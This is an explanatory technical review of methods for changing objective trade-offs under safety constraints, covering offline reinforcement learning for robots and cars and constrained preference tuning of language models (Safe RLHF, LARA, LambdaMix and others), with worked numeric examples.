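The most direct way is to make the preference weights $\omega$ an input to the policy. *An Offline Adaptation Framework for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to train such a policy. Both use logs that record which weights the behaviour policy was following. D4MORL, a benchmark of simulated robots with conflicting goals, supplies such logs.

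The first method, PEDA, trains a network to imitate the logged actions, given the state, the weights and a target for each goal's remaining reward. It resembles CDT with several reward targets. The second, MODF, trains one critic per goal and gives $\omega$ to the critics as well as the policy. This avoids the error of adding each goal's separately learned best value. At the earlier junction with equal weights, both critics estimate the value of turning left, 10 for speed and 0 for comfort, which gives the correct weighted total of 5.

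Lin and colleagues got poor results from the imitation approach on DSRL data. The approach needs an accurate prediction of the return that each preference can achieve, which is difficult when many logged trajectories are far from optimal.

*Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Actions* (Khan, Nahim and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to choices between separate options, such as which lane to take, where averaging two good options can produce a bad one. Its method, QDFM, starts with one action and jumps randomly to others at rates that a network learns. Training draws new weights $\omega$ at random for each batch and favours jumps to actions with a high $\exp(\beta\,\omega^\top Q)$, where $Q$ holds one value per goal and $\beta$ sets how strongly value counts.

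They compared it with CQL, a standard offline algorithm that also received the weights. One measure was hypervolume, the volume of outcomes that at least one of a method's policies matches or beats on every goal. The table gives each method's hypervolume as a fraction of the hypervolume of the best logged trade-offs.

| Task | Goals | Hypervolume, CQL | Hypervolume, QDFM | Different trade-offs, CQL | Different trade-offs, QDFM |
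|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | 2 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1 | 15 |
| Resource Gathering | 3 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 1 | 4 |

On Deep Sea Treasure, CQL had the slightly higher hypervolume even though changing its weights achieved nothing. A single good compromise can produce a high hypervolume, so a high score doesn't mean that a policy is adjustable.

On MO-Hopper, a D4MORL task with continuous actions, QDFM reached 98.9% of the logs' hypervolume, compared with 96.0% for an earlier diffusion method. None of these tests had a safety constraint.

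QDFM's critic has a possible weakness. As Khan and colleagues define it, the critic takes only the state and action as inputs, and the weights are applied afterwards in a weighted sum. Its estimate is therefore linear in the weights, but the slope of the true optimal value changes wherever a change in the weights changes the best later choice. A critic that takes the weights $\omega$ as an input, like MODF's, can represent these changes in slope.

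### A caution setting for a planner

Designers can also train on a single label for how risky each logged trajectory was. *MoMo* (Syed, Parimi and Williams, 2026) does this for a planner that proposes a series of waypoints between a start and a goal. The user sets a number $\Delta$ from 0 (most cautious) to 1 (most willing to take risks).

Each trajectory's label is the average of its highest step costs, where a step's cost usually rises as the agent gets closer to an obstacle. An average over all steps could be low even when the agent passes close to an obstacle, because most steps may be clear. Suppose a drive has 100 steps, of which 12 are close to the wall and cost 0.8 each, and the rest cost 0. The average over all steps is 0.096, but the average over the worst steps is 0.8. Training then rescales the labels to run from 0 to 1.

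The label can still miss a short close pass. The formula defines the worst steps as those with a cost at or above the 90th percentile. If only 5 of the 100 steps cost 0.8 and the rest cost 0, the 90th percentile is 0, so every step qualifies and the label falls to 0.04. A drive that briefly brushes the wall can therefore count as very cautious.

MoMo works as follows:

1. Train an encoder that turns each state into a short vector, so that states likely to follow one another end up close together.
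2. Let $\Delta$ rescale and shift the encoder's internal signals. A state near the wall can then be a likely next waypoint at $\Delta = 1$ and an unlikely one at $\Delta = 0$.
3. Predict how the vectors change over time with a matrix that also depends on $\Delta$:

$$A_\Delta = A_0 + U(\Delta)V(\Delta)^\top.$$

The first part is common to all settings, and the second makes a small correction for the chosen one.

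4. To plan, solve a set of linear equations for the vectors between start and goal, then replace each with the nearest recorded state.

Syed and colleagues tested it in six simulated environments. In the table, a correlation of 1 means that the average cost of the planned waypoints always rises with $\Delta$. Roughness measures how unevenly that cost changes, so lower is better.

| Environment | Correlation | Cost at $\Delta=1$ minus cost at $\Delta=0$ | Roughness |
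|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, four obstacles | 0.99 | 9.37 | 1.32 |
| Point robot, hazard contours | 0.99 | 2.36 | 0.78 |
| Point robot, indoor scene | 0.91 | 7.29 | 1.42 |
| Drone | 0.87 | 3.42 | 3.08 |
| Four-legged robot, indoor scene | 0.82 | 3.82 | 1.64 |
| Robot arm | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.29 |

The comparison methods added $\Delta$ to the state, and most responded weakly or erratically. But MoMo wasn't best on every measure. In the point robot's indoor scene, one comparison method had a higher correlation (0.96) and a cost range twice as wide as MoMo's. Another had a smoother curve there, but its cost moved in the wrong direction.

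These results are for the planned paths, and a robot following the waypoints could still come closer to an obstacle. MoMo has no hard constraint either. Setting $\Delta$ to 0 is meant to produce behaviour like the most cautious in the data, which may not be safe, and the last step can replace a safe planned point with an unsafe recorded one. Syed and colleagues also assume that riskier trajectories are more efficient, but in real logs some drivers pass close to the wall out of clumsiness, with no gain in efficiency.

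### Combining critics while the system is running

The Pinterest system described earlier adds the estimates of its two critics with a weight $\alpha$. No network takes this weight as an input, so changing the trade-off only requires changing one number in a configuration file.

Before a live test, Zhou and colleagues try many values of $\alpha$ on logged requests. They keep only the requests where the new policy would have made the logged choice, measure the results, and discard any setting that another beats on both goals. The managers then pick from the remaining settings. In live tests, the system raised the share of successful sessions, Pinterest's main measure of engagement, by 0.13%.

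This evaluation and the critics' estimates both depend on each request being a single decision. The logged choices were random among 49 options, so the logged choice matches the new policy's choice in about one request in 49. Over a sequence of ten such choices, the chance that all ten match would be about 1 in $8 \times 10^{16}$.

For long sequences, the critics have to account for which policy will make the later choices. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* describes a method that does this even when the whole reward is unknown until after training.

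In this construction, which the 2026 paper builds on, a vector $z$ represents the reward, and both the values and the policy take $z$ as an input. When the operator supplies a reward, the method computes the matching $z$ from the logs and runs the policy with that $z$. If the values are exact, the policy is optimal for any reward that is a weighted sum of the learned features. But the policy maximizes over all actions, so it is exposed to extrapolation error unless the designers restrict it to actions familiar from the logs.

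### Adjusting how far the policy departs from the logs

LION, the method behind the automatic searches described earlier, makes closeness to the data adjustable. Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2022), in *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train several networks to predict the next state and reward, and one to copy the logged controller. They then train the policy on simulated trajectories to maximise

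$$\sum_t \gamma^t\left[\lambda\,\hat r_t - (1-\lambda)\,\|a_t - a_t^\beta\|^2\right],$$

where $\hat r_t$ is the lowest reward that any of the networks predicts and $a_t^\beta$ is the action the logged controller would take. Training draws $\lambda$ mostly from the extremes, with about three quarters of the values within 0.05 of 0 or 1, because behaviour in between is easier to learn.

An operator starts at $\lambda = 0$, checks that the policy behaves like the original controller, and then raises $\lambda$ in small steps. This avoids starting with a policy much worse than the original controller. On one dataset, an earlier offline method scored −243, while the original controller scored about −75.

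At its best setting, LION matched or beat the best earlier method on 13 of 16 datasets from a simulated industrial plant. Swazinna and colleagues also used an existing method, MOPO, to train separate policies at a range of settings. MOPO policies with almost the same setting often behaved very differently, so an operator moving between them would get unpredictable results. On one dataset, loosening a cautious setting in small steps until performance first fell gave a score of −70.8 with LION and −87.8 with MOPO.

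AutoLION, the automated version, needs a different search when the number of trials is limited. Swazinna and colleagues found that gradual searches like the one described earlier did much worse under this limit, while a search that picks all its trial settings in advance did only slightly worse.

Closeness to the data isn't the same as safety, since $\lambda = 0$ also copies the logged drivers' scrapes.

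### Changing preferences inside a hard constraint

An operator should be able to ask for more speed without also getting more collisions. Treating safety as one more weighted goal can't ensure this, because the policy's safety then depends on the weights. A Lagrange multiplier found for one preference may be too small for another, since putting more weight on speed increases the reward for risky driving.

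The feasible region offers a better starting point. Keswani and colleagues and *Safe Score Matching* both define it by violations alone and seek reward only inside it. The region therefore stays the same when the preferences change. A designer could combine it with adjustable preferences as follows:

1. Learn $V_h$ and $Q_h$ once from the logs, without using any reward.
2. Train reward critics that take $\omega$ as an input, and exclude later actions with $Q_h > 0$ from their targets. Otherwise the critics would count rewards that the car can't safely collect, as at the earlier fork.
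3. Train a policy that takes $\omega$ as an input, with FISOR's two goals. In infeasible states, the policy should ignore $\omega$.
4. While driving, discard candidate actions with $Q_h > 0$ and use $\omega$ only to choose among the rest.

Return to the parked truck, where the drivers waited 60% of the time, passed wide 30% and passed close 10%. Suppose that the advantages for speed are 0, 1 and 2, those for comfort are 1, 0 and −1, and no later choice depends on the weights. At a temperature of 3, the policy would be:

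| Action | Comfort weight 0.2, no safety rule | Comfort weight 0.2, with safety rule | Comfort weight 0.8, with safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10% | 25% | 92% |
| Pass wide | 30% | 75% | 8% |
| Pass close (unsafe) | 60% | 0 | 0 |

This design combines existing parts and would inherit their errors. When a passenger wants speed, the car is pushed towards the edge of the safe region, where a small error in $Q_h$ matters most. The car could therefore be safe at one preference and unsafe at another under the same rule.

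### How close existing methods come

Lin and colleagues' method, PDOA, handles both preferences and cost limits from logs, but it converts each limit into another weight. The user supplies a few examples of the desired behaviour instead of numbers, and the method estimates which weights would produce it. It then raises the weights on cost to be cautious. For example, if the estimated weight is 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.05, averaging over the highest tenth of the likely values raises it to 0.39.

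In tests on robots with two goals and a speed limit, PDOA came close to the best results obtainable by searching over all the weights, with few violations. A weight on cost is still a soft requirement, though, so it doesn't rule violations out.

*Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, from the same year, keeps the constraints separate.

 That 2024 paper trains one policy for a range of preferences by combining the gradients of the goals and the constraints.

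The closest theoretical result is in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, October 2026). Its algorithm explores safely once, without knowing the preference, and can then use the collected data to compute a safe policy for any preference. With high probability, every policy it runs satisfies the constraints.

Designers can't simply train without constraints and remove the unsafe policies afterwards. Suppose that an unsafe policy scores 9 for both speed and comfort, while one safe policy scores 6 for speed and 3 for comfort, and another scores 3 for speed and 6 for comfort. The unsafe policy beats both safe ones on every goal, so unconstrained training may keep only that one, and removing it would leave no policies.

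Their algorithm also replaces the weighted sum. For each goal, it measures how far a policy falls short of the best safe value, multiplies by the weight, and tries to make the largest shortfall small. At the earlier junction, the best values are 10 for speed and 8 for comfort. With equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 4 for the left road, 5 for the right road and 3 for the third road, which no weighted sum would select. (The actual formula is a smoothed version of this rule.)

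However, the safety guarantee is for average cost. The algorithm starts with a known safe policy and mixes it with the new one. Suppose the limit is 2, the safe policy has a cost of 1 and the new policy might have a cost of 5. The algorithm then uses the safe policy in 75% of episodes, for an average cost of 2, but each of the other 25% may have a cost of 5. The limit has to be above the safe policy's cost, so it can't be zero.

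The setting also differs greatly from a car with existing logs, because it has a finite number of states and the algorithm collects its own data. Li and colleagues' algorithm can run without a known safe policy, but it then violates the constraints by a bounded total amount while it looks for one. Each new preference requires more computation but no new data. The bound on lost performance is very loose. With 100 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and the costs above, reducing its main term to 1 would take about $5 \times 10^{20}$ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

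Geometric Pareto Control, or GPC (Wu and Scaglione, 2026), does aim to satisfy hard constraints. It assumes that the designers know the system's physics and limits, as they often do for a power grid. Before deployment, GPC solves an optimisation problem for many operating conditions and many weightings of the goals, always within the constraints. Neural networks then arrange the solutions on a continuous map. At each step, the controller takes milliseconds to find its place on the map, move towards the current priorities and convert the new position into an action.

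GPC computes the priorities from the measured state, so the user doesn't choose them. Each goal has an urgency $\delta$ between 0 and 1, and its priority grows with $e^{k\delta/\epsilon} - 1$, where $k$ and $\epsilon$ are constants. When nothing is urgent, the goals count equally. As the system approaches a safety limit, the priority of moving away from that limit rises steeply.

Wu and Scaglione prove that an action is feasible if the controller's position stays close enough to the map. The permitted distance is

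$$\frac{\gamma_{\min}}{L_f K_{D_u}},$$

where $\gamma_{\min}$ is the smallest safety margin on the map, and $L_f$ and $K_{D_u}$ limit how fast the constraints change with the action and the action with the position. The proof requires every point on the map to have a positive margin throughout the modelled conditions. They report better safety and feasibility than strong optimisation and safe-learning baselines on control, multi-robot navigation and power-grid tasks. But a designer who has only driving logs can't solve the optimisation problems that the map is built from.

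| Method | Who sets the preferences | Safety requirement | What training needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDOA | The user, through examples | Average cost | Logs with varied behaviour |
| Li and colleagues' algorithm | The user, through weights | Average cost per step or episode, with a limit above zero | Finite states and its own exploration |
| GPC | The controller, from the current state | Hard, under the proof's assumptions | An accurate model of the physics and constraints |

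None of these methods lets a user change preferences under a hard constraint learned from logs.

### Why turning the dial may not help

The logs may contain no good examples for some preferences. If every driver was in a hurry, the policy has few examples of comfortable driving to learn from, and when asked for comfort it may produce a slightly slower version of hurried driving. Swazinna and colleagues saw a similar problem when they trained policies to aim for different returns. The logged returns hardly varied, and the policies learned few different behaviours.

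More goals make this worse. If weights change in steps of 0.1, two goals can be weighted in 11 ways, three in 66 and five in 1,001. Few datasets will include good driving for every weighting.

Even a perfect policy may respond unevenly to changes in the preference setting. At the junction with two roads, a weighted sum selects the left road for every comfort weight below about 0.56 and the right road for every weight above it. A passenger could therefore move the setting from 0.1 to 0.5 without changing the route, then get a different one by moving it to 0.6. The point where the route changes also depends on the units, since measuring speed in kilometres per hour instead of metres per second multiplies its reward by 3.6. Designers should therefore put the goals on comparable scales before training and label the settings by their measured results.

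### Sweeping the weights

Testers can check both the preferences and the safety of such a policy with one set of runs:

1. Choose a grid of weights that includes the extremes. Run the policy at every setting from the same starting conditions, so that differences between settings don't come from easier or harder trips.
2. For each setting, record the total for each goal, the highest value of $h$ and the share of episodes with any violation.
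3. Plot each goal against its weight. If the line is flat, look for missing behaviour in the logs. If it jumps, add settings around the jump and check whether the route or manoeuvre changed there.
4. Plot the goals against each other and count the clearly different outcomes. Don't rely on hypervolume alone.
5. Plot violations against the weights. Under a hard constraint, the line should stay at zero. If violations rise with the weight on speed, the preference is affecting safety.
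6. Repeat some runs with the weights changing partway through. A policy trained with fixed weights may never have seen the states that such a change produces.
7. Let operators choose only from the range that passed, and repeat the sweep after any retraining.

Testing several settings also requires more episodes per setting than testing one. The earlier figure of 299 clean episodes to rule out a 1% failure rate applies to a single policy. If 11 settings each fail slightly more than 1% of the time, the chance that at least one passes by luck is about 43%. Keeping that chance below 5% requires 537 clean episodes per setting, or about 5,900 in total.

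## The same problem in language models trained on fixed preference data

A company tuning a chatbot faces a version of the car designers' problem. It wants helpful answers and few harmful ones, and it has a fixed set of human judgements about answers that earlier models wrote. After training, it may want a different balance between the two for a children's app or a medical service.

The prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action, helpfulness is the reward and harm is the cost. The model before tuning, called the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, takes the place of the behaviour policy. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a network called a reward model learns to give answers scores that predict their choices. A cost model learns to score harm in the same way.

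Extrapolation error also occurs in language models. A tuned model can produce answers that the reward model scores too highly because the preference data contains nothing similar. The usual remedy is to penalize the tuned model for moving away from the reference model. Many methods generate new answers during training, which is safe because no user sees them. But if only learned models score those answers, the human preference data stays fixed.

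### How the weight on harm disappears into the model

For one prompt $x$, tuning with a fixed weight $\lambda$ on cost looks for the probabilities $\pi(y \mid x)$ of answers $y$ that maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\bigl[r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y)\bigr] - \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the price of moving away from the reference model. Setting the derivative to zero, as in the derivation of FISOR's weights, gives the same kind of product:

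$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The temperature is $1/\beta$. Suppose someone asks how to clear a blocked drain, and $\beta = 1$:

| Answer | Reference share | $r$ | $c$ | Share at $\lambda=0$ | Share at $\lambda=2$ | Share at $\lambda=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 5% | 11% | 12% |
| Suggest a plunger | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 36% | 73% | 85% |
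| Suggest a fast but poisonous chemical mixture | 0.3 | 2 | 1 | 59% | 16% | 3% |

The tuned model stores only the final share of each answer. Comparing it with the reference model recovers $r - \lambda c$, up to a constant for each prompt, but not $r$ and $c$ separately. At $\lambda = 2$, the poisonous mixture and the refusal both have a combined score of 0, so an operator who wants a more cautious model can't tell from the two models which answer to make rarer.

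With a saved cost model, the operator can change the trade-off after training more easily for a language model than for a car. The cost of a complete answer doesn't depend on any later choice, so the same cost model is valid at every $\lambda$. The junction error, where separately learned values add up to something no policy can achieve, doesn't arise. The operator can generate several complete answers and reweight them by $\exp(-(\lambda_{\text{new}} - \lambda_{\text{old}})\,c/\beta)$.

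The difficulty returns when the model writes, because it produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the right probability for the first token depends on all possible continuations and on $\lambda$. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) explains that calculating this probability exactly would require summing over every possible complete answer. Methods that steer each token therefore rely on approximations.

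### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) used Lagrangian training in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for language models. Earlier training often asked annotators for one overall preference, so they had to weigh helpfulness against harm themselves. Dai and colleagues asked about the two separately, and agreement between annotators rose from 62% for the single question to 69% for helpfulness and 67% for safety.

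Comparisons alone can't show which answers are unsafe, because people would make the same choices if every answer to a prompt had a cost 5 units higher. Annotators therefore also labelled each answer safe or unsafe, checking 14 categories of harm. Training pushes the cost model's score above zero for unsafe answers and below zero for safe ones, so a limit on cost can be set relative to the boundary between them.

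Dai and colleagues tuned Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot, in three rounds. On their evaluation prompts, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. They also tried seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one goal but worsened the other, and weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adaptive multiplier. In theory, the right fixed weight gives the same optimum, so the multiplier's advantage probably comes from how training proceeds or from gaps between the weights tested.

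Each round of the experiment collected new answers and new human labels, so it wasn't strictly offline. It also didn't prove the constraint held. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to meet its constraint.

### Solving the constraint from a fixed dataset

*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) provides such a guarantee for a fixed batch of comparisons. An "oracle" is a source of preferences, such as a group of people or a criterion like safety. The method maximises one oracle's score while keeping the other's average score above a floor. This is equivalent to putting a limit $l$ on average cost, where cost is the negative of the second oracle's score.

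Because the optimal policy for any $\lambda$ has the exponential form above, the search over policies reduces to a search for one number. In the notation used here, the dual problem is to minimise

$$g(\lambda) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\log \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(r - \lambda c)/\beta}\right] + \lambda l, \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

Its slope is $l$ minus the policy's average cost. For the drain question with a limit of 0.1, the slope is negative at $\lambda = 2$, where the average cost is 0.16, and positive at $\lambda = 4$, where it is 0.03. The minimum is at $\lambda \approx 2.55$, where the average cost equals the limit.

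Latham and Moharrami's first algorithm moves $\lambda$ down this slope for $T$ steps. With high probability, the policy exceeds the true limit by at most

$$\varepsilon + \frac{\hat L R}{T+1},$$

where $\varepsilon$ bounds the error in the learned scores for the constrained goal, $R$ is the largest $\lambda$ considered and $\hat L$ bounds how quickly the slope changes. More computation shrinks the second term, but only better data or a better error bound shrinks the first.

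A second algorithm tightens the limit by $\varepsilon$ beforehand. For example, $\varepsilon = 0.03$ lowers the cost limit from 0.1 to 0.07, which raises $\lambda$ to about 2.94. The true average cost then meets the original limit with high probability. If the algorithm can't certify that any policy meets the tightened limit by some margin, it stops without returning one.

The proofs assume finite lists of prompts and answers, exact averages over them, and scores that are linear in features known beforehand. The error bound can be extremely loose. Its general formula includes a factor of about $e^{2B}$, where $B$ limits the size of the score model's parameters. In the experiment, the largest fitted size was about 116, so this factor exceeds $10^{100}$. The bound is then just its cap of $2B = 232$, while the policy changed average helpfulness by only 0.24.

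That experiment used about 74,000 training comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset, and reversed the usual roles by maximising safety while requiring helpfulness of at least −0.647. The policy chose between the two recorded answers to each prompt. Estimated safety rose from −1.90 to −1.60. Estimated helpfulness rose from −0.89 to −0.648, just below the floor, and was −0.629 on the test data, above it. This shows that the search works on real comparisons, but the scores come from the learned models, so it doesn't show that people would find the chosen answers safer.

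If the limit changes, the learned scores stay valid because the limit appears only in the search for $\lambda$. Designers need to repeat that search and rebuild the policy. Rebuilding takes little compute for a short list of answers, but a language model that stores the policy in its parameters has to be tuned again. A new definition of harm also requires new labels and a new cost model.

### An average is not a limit on every answer

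Dai and colleagues started with a hard constraint, $c(x,y) \le 0$ for every answer the model might give. They replaced it with a limit on the average of $c(x,y)$ because they considered the hard constraint difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning.

Unlike the costs in control tasks, Safe RLHF's costs can be negative, so even a limit of zero lets safe answers offset harmful ones. For example, nine answers with a cost of −1 each and one with a cost of 9 average 0. Latham and Moharrami state that their guarantee doesn't cover individual prompts or answers, or a change in what users ask.

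The exponential formula can't produce a hard constraint at any finite $\lambda$, because every answer the reference model might give keeps some probability. A hard constraint gives harmful answers zero weight. For the drain question, the model would then refuse 13% of the time and suggest a plunger 87% of the time. Average helpfulness would be 0.87, compared with 0.98 under the average limit of 0.1.

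A filter that discards answers with a positive predicted cost would approximate this, but it would repeat the cost model's mistakes. The cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on all three rounds classified about 86% of test answers correctly.

Language models do have one advantage over cars. A car can reach a state where every action leads to a crash, whereas a chatbot can nearly always refuse, so a safe answer usually exists. (Refusing isn't always harmless, for example when someone describes an overdose.)

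### Recalculating the weight without retraining

LARA, from *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), leaves the reference model unchanged and keeps $\lambda$ outside it:

1. Generate several answers to each of a small set of prompts, and score them for reward and cost.
2. Find the $\lambda$ that brings the estimated average cost to the limit. Average cost never rises with $\lambda$, so a binary search is enough.
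3. For each user, generate $N$ complete answers and return the one with the highest $r - \lambda c$.

When the limit changes, the operator repeats only step 2, with the same scored answers.

On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the search gave $\lambda = 0.6$. Smaller values broke the limit, and larger ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. Safe RLHF, which retrains the model, still had the best balance of helpfulness and harm.

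The evidence is weaker than the score models' results suggest. When GPT-4o-mini judged the chosen answers, changing $\lambda$ made little difference to its judgments. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate score models. Another possible explanation is that a higher $\lambda$ selects answers that satisfy the cost model but aren't much less harmful.

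A bound on average harm can still hold after this adjustment if the scores are right and later prompts resemble those used in step 2. The bound applies to sampling complete answers from the exponential formula, and picking the best of $N$ only approximates that sampling. Chittepu and colleagues call the method a heuristic when it uses the same $\lambda$ to guide each token.

### Averaging the parameters of separately tuned models

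Another approach, from *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023), tunes one copy of a model for each goal and then takes a weighted average of the copies' parameters. If a user wants to weight two goals 70% and 30%, each parameter in the combined model is 70% of its value in the first copy plus 30% of its value in the second. The result is a single model that runs at normal speed.

Neural networks aren't linear, so there is no obvious reason for the average to work. Rame and colleagues assume that, for each goal, the blended model scores at least as well as the same blend of the copies' scores:

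$$R_k\Bigl(\sum_i w_i \theta_i\Bigr) \ge \sum_i w_i R_k(\theta_i),$$

where $\theta_i$ are the parameters of copy $i$. They found support for this in tests on text, images and simulated movement, but proved only an approximate version for a simplified case. All copies have to start from the same pretrained model, which keeps their parameters close together.

On two summarisation tasks, parameter averaging scored 0.367 and 1.176 for the area between the models' results and an ideal point, where lower is better. Separate training at many weightings scored 0.340 and 1.186.

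If the assumption holds when $R_k$ is the negative of cost, it gives a bound on average harm. An equal blend of two copies with average costs of 1 and 3 would have an average cost of at most 2, and if both copies were within a limit, every blend of them would be too. But the assumption isn't guaranteed to hold for a new pair of copies. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) warns that when the copies differ widely, the blend can do poorly on every goal.

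One likely weakness is that neither copy ever learns from answers that the blend produces. LambdaMix, from *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, November 2026), addresses this by training the parts together. It keeps the main model fixed and adds one adapter, a small set of extra parameters, for each goal. In each training step, it:

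1. picks a pair of weights, such as 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.7 for harmlessness;
2. mixes the adapters in those proportions and generates a group of answers;
3. scores each answer for both goals and combines the scores with the same two weights;
4. updates both adapters.

Karouzos and Aletras tested whether the same weights need to control both the mixture and the scoring. They varied the mixture in a 9-billion-parameter model after training and measured how much each average score changed. A higher hypervolume is better.

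| What varied in training | Hypervolume | Range in helpfulness | Range in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture and scoring weights | 0.874 | 1.93 | 1.98 |
| Mixture only | 0.814 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Scoring weights only | 0.796 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Neither | 0.820 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

The control had much more effect when both varied. LambdaMix also had a higher hypervolume on all four models than every parameter-averaging method in the comparison. Its training used 32,000 generated answers, compared with 64,000 for two separate copies and 160,000 for five models with fixed weights.

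LambdaMix has no bound on harm. Karouzos and Aletras warn that users can turn down the weight on harmlessness, and they recommend testing the settings and restricting them where needed. Even when the average score changes with the weights as intended, the score for a single answer may not. As they raised the weight on helpfulness from 0 to 0.5 to 1, the harmlessness score for one question about marketing fell from 10.6 to 5.8, then rose to 7.8.

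### Combining predictions while the model writes

Instead of averaging parameters, an operator can run several tuned models side by side and multiply their probabilities. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, derive this from the exponential formula. If each model is optimal for its own reward, $\pi_i \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r_i/\beta}$, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1, then

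$$\prod_i \pi_i^{w_i} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i r_i\right),$$

which is the optimal policy for the weighted reward. For complete answers the result is exact, but Shi and colleagues apply it token by token to make it practical. They also prove that the best policy for a weighting may not be among the models that parameter averaging can produce.

With equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, their method earned 12.8% more reward than parameter averaging. It did worse than retraining when balancing harmlessness against humour, and it has to run every model for each token.

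A harm limit that each model meets may not survive the combination. Suppose each of two models gives the same harmful answer 10% of the time, but they prefer different safe answers:

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Equal combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answer A | 89% | 1% | 33% |
| Safe answer B | 1% | 89% | 33% |
| Harmful answer | 10% | 10% | 35% |

Multiplication favours answers that score acceptably under both models, including harmful ones. Shi and colleagues also allow negative weights, so an operator could use a safety model to make answers less safe.

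PRISM, from *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), uses similar algebra but also models bad answers. One network learns a separate mode for each goal, plus a negative mode for answers that fail on *any* goal. To generate text, PRISM adds the goal modes' predictions and subtracts the negative mode's. The operator can change the weights in this sum because the ideal modes don't depend on them.

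On science questions, PRISM beat the best comparison method by 17.8 points on one small model but by only 0.6 on another. Liang and colleagues also report that PRISM had the best results among reinforcement learning methods on helpfulness and safety. In Karouzos and Aletras's tests, LambdaMix had a higher hypervolume than their adapted version of PRISM. PRISM's negative mode makes bad answers less likely but not impossible, so PRISM doesn't bound harm either.

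### Giving the model weights or written rules

The simplest way to give a model the weights is to put them in the prompt and train the model to follow them. On the same 9-billion-parameter model, this changed average helpfulness by only 0.30 and harmlessness by 0.38, compared with nearly 2 for each with LambdaMix. As with CDT's cost target, a model can take a number as input but barely change its behavior in response.

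Written rules can express distinctions that a weight can't. In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) train models to follow a "safety config", a description of what a particular organisation allows. A game studio's config, for example, permits blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs. Training uses many synthetic configs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt.

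Adding a config to the instructions of an existing model, GPT-4o-mini, lowered its score on Zhang and colleagues' controllability measure from 0.281 to 0.251, and adding five examples as well lowered it to 0.222. Zhang and colleagues report that the models they trained followed configs much better, including configs they hadn't seen in training.

Their measure scores a helpful safe answer as high as 1, a helpful unsafe answer as low as −1, and a refusal 0. A model that gives 30 helpful safe answers and 10 helpful unsafe ones can therefore get the same score as one that gives 20 helpful safe answers and refuses 20 times. Anyone using the score to judge safety also needs the number of unsafe answers.

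Written rules don't put a mathematical bound on harm, so Zhang and colleagues rely on access control. The provider reviews each config and corrects it if necessary, and ordinary users can't change it. This is closer to a control that operators can tighten but not loosen, although it depends on the reviewer and on whether the model follows the config.

### One answer or many steps

Several lessons from control also apply to language models. Costs have to be right in absolute terms, an average limit can hide rare serious harm, and an adjustable setting needs testing at every permitted value. The main difference is that training can treat a whole answer as one choice. A 2% chance of a harmful answer is then the risk for the whole exchange, and an error in one answer's cost estimate doesn't spread to the estimates for earlier answers.

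Gong and colleagues didn't apply Safe RLHF's approach to robots. They argue that first learning reward and cost models works when each decision stands alone, but that errors in those models accumulate over long control tasks.

The single-choice assumption is already weaker in a conversation, because several answers that each look harmless can add up to dangerous instructions. Dai and colleagues applied Safe RLHF only to single exchanges and left longer conversations for future work.

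An agent that uses a language model to browse, write code and send messages loses most of the advantage. If each step has an independent 2% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful action in 50 steps is 64%. The agent's actions also change what it can do next. Once it has emailed a customer list to the wrong person, refusing the next request doesn't undo the harm, so its designers again need to know which states can still be kept safe. The value of a step also depends on later choices, so the junction error can return.
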